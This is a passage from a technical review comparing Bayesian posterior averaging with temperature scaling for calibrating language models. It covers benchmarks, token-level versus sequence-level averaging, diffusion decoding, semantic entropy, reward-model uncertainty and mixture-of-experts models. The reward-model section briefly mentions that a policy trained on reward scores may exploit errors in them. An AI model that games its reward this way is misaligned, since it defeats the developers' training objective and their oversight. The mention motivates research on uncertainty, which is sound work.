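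With 10,234 questions, the differences between the methods almost disappear. Every run had the same number of steps, so the larger sets got far fewer passes. The differences may shrink partly because ordinary fine-tuning no longer overtrains, and a baseline with early stopping would have helped to separate this effect from that of having more data.

A method that has failed to learn can also have a low ECE. On the 640-question set, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had an ECE of 1.6% with *BLoB*, but its accuracy was 50.1%, which is chance. With ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was 57.4%.

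On MathVerse, by contrast, ScalaBL improved accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do. Its accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model was 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, and it was about four points ahead with the two smaller models. On SymbolicRegressionQA, where 10,000 training questions left little overconfidence to correct, ordinary fine-tuning had a lower NLL (0.092) than *BLoB* (0.102) or ScalaBL (0.141).

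### Unfamiliar questions and noisy images

Averaging predictions over the weight posterior should work better than a fixed temperature under distribution shift. Samplawski and colleagues tuned models on OpenBookQA and tested them on five subjects from a corrected version of MMLU (biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics). The table shows NLL averaged over the five subjects.

| Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | *BLoB* | ScalaBL |
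|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 8 billion | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 14 billion | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

Temperature scaling beats *BLoB* in 14 of these 15 combinations of model and subject. This is stronger evidence against averaging than Yang and colleagues found on Llama-2 7B, where scaling and Laplace-LoRA performed about equally well. The overconfidence on MMLU seems similar enough to that on OpenBookQA for one temperature to reduce both.

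Temperature scaling can also make predictions worse after a distribution shift. Qwen3-4B tuned on logic problems written as formulas was already well calibrated on formulas, and scaling slightly improved its NLL there, from 0.288 to 0.286. On circuit drawings, scaling raised the same model's NLL from 0.773 to 0.848, probably because the model was slightly underconfident on formulas, so the fitted temperature sharpened its predictions and worsened its existing overconfidence on drawings. *BLoB* had an NLL of 0.676 in this test. Across both directions of the shift, it beat scaling in all four tests with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models but in only one of four with the smaller ones. In two of those wins its accuracy was also about 10 to 14 points higher, so it had learned a rule that transferred better, which is a separate benefit from better calibration.

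For SLAKE, Samplawski and colleagues added random noise to the X-rays and other scans at test time. Accuracy fell for every method as the noise grew. At the highest noise level, the model with ordinary fine-tuning still had low entropy on the questions it got wrong, while those using BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain. Temperature scaling was competitive with these methods. High entropy on wrong answers is weak evidence by itself, since a model that gave every answer 50% would do best on this measure. A better test would check whether entropy rises more on wrong answers than on right ones.

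### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning uses a model's predictions to help select its training data. Samplawski and colleagues began with ten labelled examples from SymbolicRegressionQA. In each round they trained a new adapter for 1,000 steps, scored 1,000 random unlabelled examples and labelled the ten with the highest scores. The score was mutual information for the posterior methods and entropy for the point estimates.

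All the posterior methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower NLL than the point estimates, but they ranked differently than in calibration tests. ScalaBL did best, ensembles and Training-Free Bayesianization did well, and BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout, which is usually near the bottom in calibration tests. A good calibration score is therefore a poor guide to which method will choose the most useful examples.

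This is the benchmark's most favorable result for posterior methods, but it doesn't show that disagreement selects better examples, because the methods differed both in how they chose the data and in how they predicted from it. With the usual four examples per step, the first round makes 400 passes through ten examples, which would leave an ordinary adapter badly overconfident whichever ten it was trained on. Training the same ordinary adapter on the examples chosen by each method would isolate the effect of selection. Temperature scaling is also an awkward comparison here, because it needs labelled validation data and the task is meant to save labels.

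### The cost of ten samples

Samplawski and colleagues found that the sampling methods, with ten passes each, were similar in speed and all much slower than a single pass. Peak memory hardly changed, because the samples run one after another. Laplace-LoRA avoids repeated passes, but it was still slower than a point estimate, and its memory use grew steeply with model size. Training took little time by comparison, at 5 to 20 minutes for a typical run.

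Variance propagation tries to get the benefit of averaging from one pass. Each layer receives a mean and a variance for every input and computes a mean and a variance for every output. For a single weight $w$ and an independent input $x$, the product has

$$\mu_y = \mu_w\mu_x, \qquad \sigma_y^2 = (\sigma_w^2+\mu_w^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mu_x^2$$

If the weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25, and the input is exactly 3, the output has mean 6 and variance 2.25. The next layer takes both numbers as its input. After the last layer, the method draws logits from the resulting Gaussian and averages their softmax probabilities, which takes very little compute.

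The nonlinear parts of the network are harder. Suppose a unit replaces negative inputs with zero, and its input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is 0.40, but putting the mean through the unit gives 0. An earlier method, Streamlining, makes this kind of approximation in every layer, so its mean activations are the same as those computed with the mean weights until the last step. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact average for such units and a better approximation for the layers that normalise activations. The method still ignores correlations between activations and treats the attention pattern as certain. It rescales the variance at several layers, using factors fitted on held-out data, to stop errors from building up.

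They tested this on image classifiers and on models that answer questions about images, all trained with IVON. The table shows results for BEiT-3 on NLVR2, a test of reasoning about photographs. The last column gives the highest coverage at which the error rate is at most 1%.

| Method | Time relative to one sample | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Coverage at 1% risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 0.9 | 83.4 | 5.9 | 17.1 |
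| Mean weights with temperature scaling | 0.9 | 83.4 | 1.2 | 17.1 |
| Average of 4 samples | 4.0 | 83.1 | 3.9 | 21.8 |
| Variance propagation | 2.5 | 83.8 | 1.3 | 23.5 |

Variance propagation gave the best coverage and took less time than four samples. Across the architectures, it took two to three times as long as an ordinary pass and roughly doubled memory use. Like temperature scaling, it needs held-out labels, so it loses one advantage that averaging has over that method. Wieczorek and colleagues tested only encoders, which classify an input without writing text, and left generation to future work.

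### What temperature scaling lacks

On NLVR2, temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error but left coverage unchanged, which shows its main limit. With two possible answers, a temperature can't change how the model ranks questions by confidence. With more answers it can, but only as a side effect. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 40%, 0% and 0% on one question, and 64%, 12%, 12% and 12% on another. A temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to about 55% and 43%, which reverses their order, though nothing suggests that the new order is better. On CIFAR-100, scaling made selective answering with the mean weights slightly worse, while averaging four samples improved it.

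Temperature scaling also doesn't measure disagreement between weight samples. This may not matter for calibration alone, but it could when choosing which examples to label or send to a person.

Temperature scaling needs some labelled data, but not much, because it fits only one number. On Winogrande, Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 validation questions, 188 times as many as in the smallest training set. Anyone with that many labels would train on most of them. Mattei and Loureiro give a formula for how sharply the calibration loss curves around the best temperature. For two-choice questions with a true confidence of 75%, it implies that a temperature fitted on 100 labelled questions would typically give a confidence between 70% and 79%. With 500 questions, the range would be 73% to 77%. Yang and colleagues held out only 128 questions on small Winogrande and still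 got most of the benefit.

Fitting the temperature on a very small validation set is risky when the model is accurate. If the model answers every validation question correctly, the fit drives the temperature towards zero and makes every prediction certain. Qwen3-8B was right 96.6% of the time on ARC-Easy, so it would have about an even chance of answering 20 random questions without a mistake. Mattei and Loureiro suggest never letting the temperature fall below 1, or adding a little regularisation to the fit.

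Some more flexible corrections also need only one pass through the model. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each, which takes 20 numbers for four options. It can change the chosen answer, for better or worse, and needs careful regularisation when fitted on a small validation set. Other methods train a small network to pick a temperature for each input, so two questions with the same probabilities can get different corrections. The benchmark tests only plain temperature scaling, so it may understate how well single-pass corrections can compete.

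### Scaling after averaging

A developer can average the sampled models' predictions and then fit a temperature to the result. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so the best fit can't raise the NLL on the validation set. The fitted temperature can also be below 1, which would correct the underconfidence that averaging sometimes causes. The relevant comparison is therefore between a scaled average and a scaled point estimate.

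Samplawski and colleagues didn't test this combination. The closest evidence from language models is the *C-LoRA* experiment, in which averaging ten samples did not improve calibration once the mean weights had a fitted temperature.

Wieczorek and colleagues ran a related test on six image benchmarks. They removed the fitted factors inside the network and compared no rescaling with a single factor on the variance of the final logits. The factor cut average ECE from 4.1% to 2.2%, almost the same as the full method. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, barely changed, from 6.46 to 6.48, while the full method reached 6.20. Correcting the output therefore improved the level of confidence but not the ranking of predictions by confidence. This factor isn't quite a temperature, and the models didn't generate text, but both results suggest that averaging is worth the extra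 computation only if it improves the answers or the ranking, because scaling can supply most of the calibration.

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| A few hundred labelled questions to spare, similar to those in use | Temperature scaling |
| Plenty of training data and few passes through it | Ordinary fine-tuning, with a temperature if needed |
| Few labels and none to spare for validation | *BLoB* or ScalaBL |
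| Only one pass affordable per prediction | Temperature scaling, possibly on the mean weights of a variational method |
| The model must decline questions it is likely to get wrong | Averaging, if a test on similar questions shows better ranking |
| Choosing which examples to label | ScalaBL or an ensemble |
| Samples already in use and validation labels available | Averaging, then temperature scaling |

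## Generated text, reasoning and reward scores

When a model picks one of four letters, averaging over posterior samples means averaging each letter's probability across the samples. A written answer is a sequence of tokens, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. We can therefore average the next-token probabilities at each step or average the probability of the whole sequence, and the two methods give different results. Neither directly gives the probability that the answer is right, since a right answer can be worded in many ways.

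### Averaging whole sequences or single tokens

Suppose an answer has two tokens. One posterior sample gives each token a probability of 0.9, and another gives each 0.1. The samples' probabilities for the whole answer are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging at each token instead gives 0.5 twice, and a product of 0.25. In general, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

$$p_{\text{seq}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta_s) \qquad\quad p_{\text{tok}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta_s)$$

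where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The posterior predictive distribution, applied to the whole answer, is the sequence average on the left. For one-token answers the two formulas agree, so the distinction doesn't matter for multiple choice.

The sequence average also implies a prediction for each next token. Dividing the probability of the first $t$ tokens by that of the first $t-1$ gives

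$$p_{\text{seq}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \sum_s w_s\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta_s), \qquad w_s = \frac{p(y_{<t} \mid x, \theta_s)}{\sum_r p(y_{<t} \mid x, \theta_r)}$$

So the exact next-token average gives more weight to samples that predicted the earlier tokens well. After the first token in the example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The second token then gets a probability of 0.82, and the probability of both tokens together is again 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

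Over a long text, one sample of the model's weights comes to dominate the average, as one point did when Dold and colleagues weighted their curves by likelihood. A lead of 0.05 nats per token is enough for this after 200 tokens. This is reasonable if a person wrote the text, because the text is then evidence about which sample is better. If the model wrote the text, the weighting only indicates which sample was most likely to have written it and provides no new evidence about whether the answer is true.

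To generate text from the sequence average, it is enough to draw one posterior sample and use it for the whole answer, without computing the weights $w_s$. This takes no more passes through the network than a point estimate does, whereas token-level averaging needs all $S$ samples at every token. In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) choose token-level averaging because they consider the sequence average incompatible with generating one token at a time. The formula for $w_s$ shows that the two are compatible, although scoring a text token by token under the sequence average requires tracking every sample's weight.

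### Fitted posteriors and noise of a chosen size

Some methods for generated text use the terminology of posteriors without fitting a posterior. TokUR adds Gaussian noise to the query and key matrices in every attention layer of a released model, along the eight strongest output directions of each matrix. The noise resembles that of Training-Free Bayesianization, but its standard deviation is fixed at 0.1 rather than found by a search. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, add a random offset after each normalisation layer and also choose its size themselves. They call the result B-Trans and describe it as Bayesian-inspired, but do not claim that it is the true posterior.

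IVON-LoRA learns its Gaussian during fine-tuning, so its samples reflect how strongly the data constrain each adapter weight. In *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, Jiang and Park (2026) fit a Laplace approximation around a released model and call their method BayesER.

| Method | Source of the weight samples | Use of the samples | What the tests measured |
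|---|---|---|---|
| TokUR | Noise of a chosen size | New samples at each token, for scoring only | Ranking of right and wrong answers |
| B-Trans | Noise of a chosen size | One sample writes a whole answer | Diversity and accuracy |
| IVON-LoRA | Gaussian learned in fine-tuning | Each sample writes several whole answers | Accuracy |
| BayesER | Gaussian from curvature, with a tuned width | Ten samples averaged at every step | Accuracy and calibration |

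### TokUR: scoring a written solution

In TokUR, the unperturbed model writes a solution, and two copies with perturbed weights then give a prediction at each token. The method computes the entropy of the averaged prediction, the average entropy of the copies' predictions, and the mutual information. Summing any of these over the tokens gives a score for the solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected score equals the corresponding uncertainty about the question if the solutions are drawn from the averaged distribution, but they draw theirs from the unperturbed model.

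Most of TokUR's reported advantage over log-likelihood on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, came from summing over tokens instead of averaging. TokUR's summed mutual information detected wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an AUROC of 82.9%, while the averaged log-likelihood scored 55.4%. When Zhang and colleagues summed the log-likelihood too, it scored 81.4% without any noise in the weights.

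Their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct separate the effect of the noise from the effect of summing. The table gives AUROC in percent. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Score | MATH500, mean per token | MATH500, sum | GSM8K, mean per token | GSM8K, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, no noise | 55.4 | 79.4 | 69.0 | 73.7 |
| Entropy, no noise | 57.1 | not given | 71.2 | not given |
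| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 57.1 | 80.6 | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Mutual information | 61.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 | 71.8 |
| Length of the solution alone | – | 76.3 | – | 65.7 |

Summing a score over tokens helps because long solutions are wrong more often. On MATH500, length alone predicts errors nearly as well as any of the scores. Per token, the entropy of the averaged prediction is no better than the original model's entropy, so the noise doesn't help there. Mutual information, which would be zero without the noise, does better than plain entropy on MATH500 and worse on GSM8K.

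Mutual information does better in a test that uses the scores to choose among answers. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 solutions to each problem, ranked them by mean score per token, kept the top tenth and took the most common answer among those. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, accuracy was 52.4% using mutual information and 50.9% using log-likelihood, although results varied by more than a point between repeats. With 256 solutions per problem, the accuracies were 65.3% and 64.1%. The comparison doesn't include a plain majority vote over all the solutions, which would need no scores.

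Mutual information failed to identify the more accurate answers in factual writing. An automated judge rated about 52% of the claims written by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as correct. Keeping the half of the answers with the lowest mutual information reduced this to 45%, while keeping the half with the lowest total entropy raised it to 60%. Disagreement is low whenever the samples share an error, as when two slightly noisy copies of the model repeat the same false claim.

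None of these scores is a probability, so the TokUR experiments measure ranking and not calibration.

### Holding one sample for a whole answer

B-Trans draws its offsets once, when the prompt arrives, and keeps them for the whole answer. To test this choice, Yang and Zhang compared it with drawing new offsets at every token, using Qwen3-1.7B and the same amount of noise. Drawing new offsets at every token lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 46.4% to 40.2% and made consecutive reasoning steps less similar in meaning.

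Zhang and colleagues found instead that TokUR gave better scores when it drew new noise at each token than when it kept one draw for the whole sequence. The two results may not conflict. TokUR scores an existing solution, so new noise cannot change the text. In B-Trans, the noise affects what the model writes next, and a step that follows from one set of weights may not follow from another.

The main benefit of B-Trans is more varied answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, a single answer from B-Trans was about as accurate as one from the ordinary model, but over multiple attempts B-Trans was more likely to produce at least one correct answer. Yang and Zhang also used it to generate practice solutions for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solutions that reach the right result. After training on 400 problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 55.7% on three maths tests,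 compared with 51.5% when the ordinary model generated the practice solutions. The gain for Qwen3-8B was only 1.2 points. Yang and Zhang did not combine the samples' probabilities or check any stated confidence in either experiment.

Cong and colleagues do combine answers from different posterior samples, using minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates several outputs and picks the one with the lowest average loss against the others. For maths, they set the loss to 0 if two solutions end in the same number and 1 otherwise, so the method reduces to a majority vote.

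If each posterior sample generates the same number of solutions, an answer's share of the vote estimates its posterior predictive probability, summed over every wording of the solution. Suppose three posterior samples reach the answer 42 in 90%, 90% and 20% of their solutions. Pooling their solutions gives 42 about 67% of the vote. Using only the first sample would give it about 90%, however many solutions were generated.

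Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on GSM8K and generated 32 solutions per problem with each method. Accuracy was 66.9% for an adapter trained with AdamW. For IVON-LoRA, it was 68.3% when all 32 solutions came from the mean weights and 68.7% when four posterior samples generated eight each. Most of the gain again came from noisy training, while spreading the solutions over several weight settings added 0.4 points. With 512 solutions from 64 weight samples, they report a gain of 3.7 points, apparently over AdamW, and the advantage over the mean weights also grew. That advantage depended on first pruning the most uncertain adapter weights, since sampling them could damage the model.

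On a second task, writing short Python programs, sampling made little difference. One measure of similarity to reference programs was 87.9 for AdamW, 87.3 for the mean weights and 87.7 for the samples. Cong and colleagues could have used the vote shares on GSM8K as confidences to test calibration, but they reported only accuracy.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. At each step it predicts a distribution for every blank, and the decoder selects which blanks to fill. A filled blank becomes context for the rest, so a confident mistake can make later predictions worse. Calibration therefore matters during generation as well as after it.

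BayesER averages the predictions of ten weight samples for each blank. It counts the blanks where the averaged confidence exceeds a threshold, then fills that many, starting with those whose averaged prediction has the lowest entropy. Jiang and Park also tried ordering by mutual information, which generally worked less well on programming problems. Mutual information is also low when all the samples give the same uncertain prediction for a blank.

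The posterior is an unusual version of Laplace-LoRA because the adapter is untrained. Its matrix $B$ stays at zero, so the mean model is the released one. With $B$ at zero, changing $A$ has no effect on the predictions, so the data provide no curvature for $A$. The noise on $A$ therefore comes entirely from the prior, and only the noise on $B$ reflects the data. This makes the width of the prior matter a great deal, and Jiang and Park tuned it along with the threshold and the number of layers that receive noise.

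To measure calibration, they use the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities as its confidence. This is a poor estimate of the chance that a program works. If a program has 100 tokens, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the geometric mean is 99% but the chance that all are right is only 37%. We should therefore expect heavy overconfidence, and any method that lowers token probabilities will reduce it.

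The table gives their results for Dream-7B. Where they report more than one setting, it uses the one chosen for calibration. Each cell gives accuracy (%), ECE (percentage points) and Brier score (times 100). The ordinary decoder fills every blank where its confidence is above a threshold. The "plain entropy" decoder orders the blanks by entropy but uses only the original weights. The last column gives the Brier score for assigning every answer the same confidence, equal to BayesER's overall accuracy.

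| Task | Ordinary decoder | Plain entropy | BayesER | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 57.6 / 29.2 / 31.9 | 57.0 / 29.0 / 31.2 | 56.7 / 16.3 / 25.6 | 24.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 / 30.9 / 33.3 | 57.3 / 27.3 / 31.8 | 55.1 / 20.2 / 27.8 | 24.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 / 10.0 / 17.5 | 78.2 / 7.1 / 16.4 | 76.9 / 6.5 / 17.0 | 17.8 |
| MATH500 | 42.4 / 45.5 / 45.3 | 40.0 / 46.3 / 45.8 | 43.5 / 42.7 / 43.2 | 24.6 |
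| Countdown (number puzzles) | 18.9 / 66.5 / 58.6 | 23.9 / 60.1 / 53.2 | 27.8 / 25.7 / 22.8 | 20.1 |
| Sudoku | 97.6 / 3.1 / 2.2 | 97.6 / 3.0 / 2.3 | 97.4 / 3.0 / 2.4 | 2.5 |

Averaging clearly helps on both programming sets and on Countdown. The HumanEval result is more impressive than it looks because Jiang and Park reused the posterior they had fitted on MBPP. On GSM8K, ordering by plain entropy provides almost all the improvement. Even with averaging, the Brier score is worse on four of the six tasks than a constant confidence would give. A correction fitted on a few hundred answers with known results might remove much of the remaining error, but the experiments don't include one.

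The results with LLaDA-8B were mixed. On MBPP, BayesER lowered the ECE from 47.6% to 43.6%, but plain entropy lowered it to 44.5%. On MATH500, BayesER lowered accuracy from 38.0% to 35.4% and slightly raised the ECE.

A posterior that is too wide can make the output much less accurate. On 128 MBPP problems, with noise in the last four layers, Dream-7B's accuracy fell from 59% to zero as the prior's variance increased tenfold. If only one layer at the end of the network is noisy, the ten samples can share nearly all the computation. Averaging them on HumanEval then took 17 to 22 minutes, compared with 13 for the ordinary decoder.

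### Repeated answers from one model

Researchers usually measure uncertainty in short written answers with a single set of weights. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. For example, if the question is whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare, "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" belong in one group and "Jessica" in another. The share of answers in the largest group can serve as a confidence score, and the entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy, can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

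These confidences depend on the temperature used to generate the answers, which earlier researchers set to 0.5 or 1. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) instead chose the single temperature that minimised the token-level NLL of reference answers on a calibration set. They then drew ten answers per question from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

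The fitted temperature generally improved both calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROC of semantic entropy on SQuAD, where the answer is in a given passage, was 0.57 at a temperature of 1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.78 at the fitted value. On TriviaQA, where the model must answer from memory, it was 0.77, 0.83 and 0.85. These figures use the simplest measure, the share of answers in each group.

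Temperature scaling can improve the ranking here because it acts on every token before the model samples an answer, so it changes which answers appear and how often they agree. A single temperature also beat a small network that picks a separate temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting filler words that have little to do with the meaning.

Their scoring was lenient, since they checked up to four answers from the chosen group and counted the question as correct if any matched the reference. They also tested only short answers, for which right and wrong are fairly clear.

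This is a demanding comparison for posterior averaging, because ten answers from one model take about as much computation as one answer from each of ten posterior samples, and the fitted temperature requires no posterior. Lamb and colleagues didn't test weight samples. Zhang and colleagues included semantic entropy among their baselines, and it scored only 62.9% on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But they adapted it to repeated checks of one solution instead of repeated solutions, so that result is weak evidence about its usual form. The closest match remains the GSM8K test by Cong and colleagues, where several weight samples made little difference at 32 answers per problem.

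### Reward models

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then train a language model to write answers with high scores. The output is one number, so the choice between sequence and token averaging disappears. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ with rewards $r(y)$ and $r(y')$, the usual model of preference is

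$$p(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

A language model trained on reward scores may learn to exploit errors in them, so it matters how uncertain each score is. Some developers subtract a penalty from uncertain scores, and others use the uncertainty to decide which pairs of responses people should compare next.

Researchers have estimated a reward model's uncertainty with ensembles of LoRA adapters, ensembles of small networks on top of one frozen language model, Monte Carlo dropout and Laplace approximations. Most tried a single method. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares common ensemble and Bayesian methods under one protocol. Each method outputs a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval $r \pm \beta u$ for a chosen factor $\beta$.

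Suppose two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, each with an uncertainty of 0.3. With $\beta = 1$, the intervals run from 1.7 to 2.3 and from 0.7 to 1.3. They don't overlap, so the preference counts as confident, with a probability between 60% and 83%. With $\beta = 2$, the intervals overlap, and the probability is between 45% and 90%.

Separate intervals for two answers' rewards can overstate the uncertainty about which answer is preferred. If one ensemble member scores every answer 5 points higher than another, the intervals become wide even though the two members agree on every comparison. *RewardUQ* limits such shifts in its ensembles of small networks by adding a penalty on the sum of the two rewards in each training pair.

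These ensembles also average the rewards before converting them to a probability, which amounts to geometric pooling. If the difference between two rewards is 4 under one member and 0 under the other, the average difference is 2 and the preference probability is 88%. Averaging the members' probabilities, as the posterior predictive distribution requires, would give 74%.

The evaluation uses ECE for the preference probabilities. For the bounds, it uses a similar measure that counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them. Very wide bounds would score perfectly on this measure, so the protocol adds a ranking score that rewards confident correct preferences and penalises confident wrong ones.

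The size of the model and its starting weights had the largest effect on the results. Most earlier work started from general pretrained models, and the comparison suggests that much of it would have done better starting from a model already tuned to score answers. A developer with a weak reward model should probably improve its starting weights before choosing between an ensemble and a Laplace approximation. The comparison tested only the uncertainty estimates, so it doesn't show whether better ones would stop a language model from exploiting the reward.

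## Do the gains survive in larger models?

Most of the language-model experiments so far used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, but some models released since 2024 have more than 600 billion. Posterior averaging can improve a larger model's calibration only if the model is miscalibrated and its posterior samples disagree. The samples tend to disagree less as pretrained models grow, and these models are already well calibrated on ordinary text, though later training can make them overconfident.

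### What is left to correct

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) on about 90,000 next-token predictions from recent web text. ECE fell from 1.33 percentage points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.57 points for the 72-billion-parameter version. Most of the improvement had appeared by 14 billion parameters.

ECE measures calibration only for the most probable token, so they also fitted three corrections to the whole predicted distribution: a temperature, a separate scale and offset for each token in the vocabulary, and a small neural network. On held-out text, none of these lowered the log loss of any of 45 pretrained models by more than 0.34%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the largest reduction was about 0.02%. Many next tokens are easy to predict, though, so a model could do well on this test and still be badly calibrated on the few tokens that determine the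 answer to a hard question.

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and then use reinforcement learning to reward preferred answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's ECE on a subset of MMLU's exam questions rose from 0.7 to 7.4 points after this post-training. This result covers only one older model, but there is a general reason to expect post-training to harm calibration.

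Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 70% on two-choice questions where A is right 70% of the time. If each right answer earns one point, a model that picks A 70% of the time earns 0.58 points on average, while one that always picks A earns 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although the evidence for A is unchanged. Developers often add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the earlier model $\pi_0$. With $r(y)$ for the expected reward of answer $y$, the best probabilities are then

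$$q(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a probability of 70% becomes 99.2%, and one of 90% becomes more than 99.99%.

Posterior averaging is poorly suited to this kind of overconfidence. An adapter posterior keeps the post-trained weights frozen, so all its samples start from the same inflated probabilities, and there is no particular reason for their predictions to differ where the inflation is worst. Temperature scaling is better suited to the problem. In this idealised case, a temperature of 5.3 would return the two probabilities to about 71% and 87%.

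### The largest models tested

In 2025, Samplawski and colleagues described their 32-billion-parameter model as the largest Bayesian language model to date. The table lists it with other large models on which researchers have averaged predictions.

| Model | Parameters | Predictions averaged | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 | 671 billion each, about 37 billion used per token | One from each model | Loss and disagreement only |
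| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Samples from ScalaBL or *BLoB* | ECE from 5.1% to 4.4% or 4.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion, about 3 billion used per token | Samples from Bayesian-LoRA | ECE from 9.0% to 6.3% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 16 billion, a fraction used per token | Laplace samples over expert layers | ECE from 19.4% to 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | Samples from *BLoB* | NLL on OpenBookQA from 0.28 to 0.16, the same as temperature scaling |

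The two DeepSeek models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues included in their measurements are separate releases that share their early training, not samples from a posterior. The gain was much smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but the larger model had also made half as many passes through the data.

Anyone can download the weights of all these models. Posterior averaging needs access to the weights, so evidence about a closed frontier model would have to come from its developer.

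All the models in the table except Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the chosen set for input $x$, the layer's output is

$$h = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}(x)} g_e(x)\, E_e(x)$$

where $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $g_e(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. This makes a large model cheaper to run, since most of its parameters are idle on any one token.

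Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, fit a Laplace approximation to the second weight matrix of every expert after fine-tuning. They treat the experts as independent, so the covariance of the logits is a sum over the experts that the question used:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}(x)} J_e(x)\, \Sigma_e\, J_e(x)^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance of that expert's weights and $J_e(x)$ contains the gradients of the logits. An expert that the router rarely selected during fine-tuning keeps nearly all of its prior variance. The model should therefore be less confident when it answers questions routed to that expert, which would be sensible for unfamiliar input.

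On DeepSeekMoE-16B, average ECE over six datasets was 19.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, 15.5% for an ensemble, 7.9% for Laplace-LoRA and 6.6% for the new method. But on MMLU, the new method raised ECE from 10.1% to 11.5%. On small Winogrande, its accuracy was 70.8% and its NLL was 0.6, about the same NLL as a model with that accuracy would get by giving every answer the same confidence.

The comparisons may also be unreliable. For the other model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the ECE and NLL of ordinary fine-tuning, dropout and the ensemble on small Winogrande are identical to those Yang and colleagues published for Llama-2 7B. Two different models would not match this closely, so these baselines were probably not measured on the mixture-of-experts model. Dialameh and colleagues also list temperature scaling among their baselines but omit it from their main results.

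One of their checks does agree with earlier work. When they left the first quarter of DeepSeekMoE's layers out of the approximation, ECE on OpenBookQA was 15.2%, close to the 16.4% of ordinary fine-tuning. Leaving out the last quarter gave 7.1%, compared with 5.9% for the full method. Yang and colleagues had found that most of the variance in the logits came from layers before the output layer.

### The case that disagreement collapses

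Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement can vanish as models grow, and calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. The argument starts with several ensembles of $M$ networks each, where each ensemble averages its networks' predictions. As $M$ grows, these averages all approach the same limit, so the disagreement between them must approach zero.

For independent networks with similar predictions, the mutual information between these averages falls roughly as $1/M$. If single networks give an answer a probability of 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20, their mutual information is about 0.10 nats. For averages of ten networks, it is about 0.01 nats.

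But the disagreement between individual networks is still there. If $I$ is the choice of ensemble and $J$ is the choice of network within it, the chain rule gives

$$I(Y; I, J) = I(Y; I) + I(Y; J \mid I)$$

Larger groups move disagreement from the first term on the right to the second. Grouping doesn't change the average over all the networks or its calibration. Collapse therefore makes disagreement a worse measure of ignorance without making the averaged prediction worse.

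Kirsch tested this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, divided into groups ranging in size from one classifier to 12. Larger groups disagreed less with each other on photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, and their mutual information was slightly less useful for identifying those photographs as unfamiliar.

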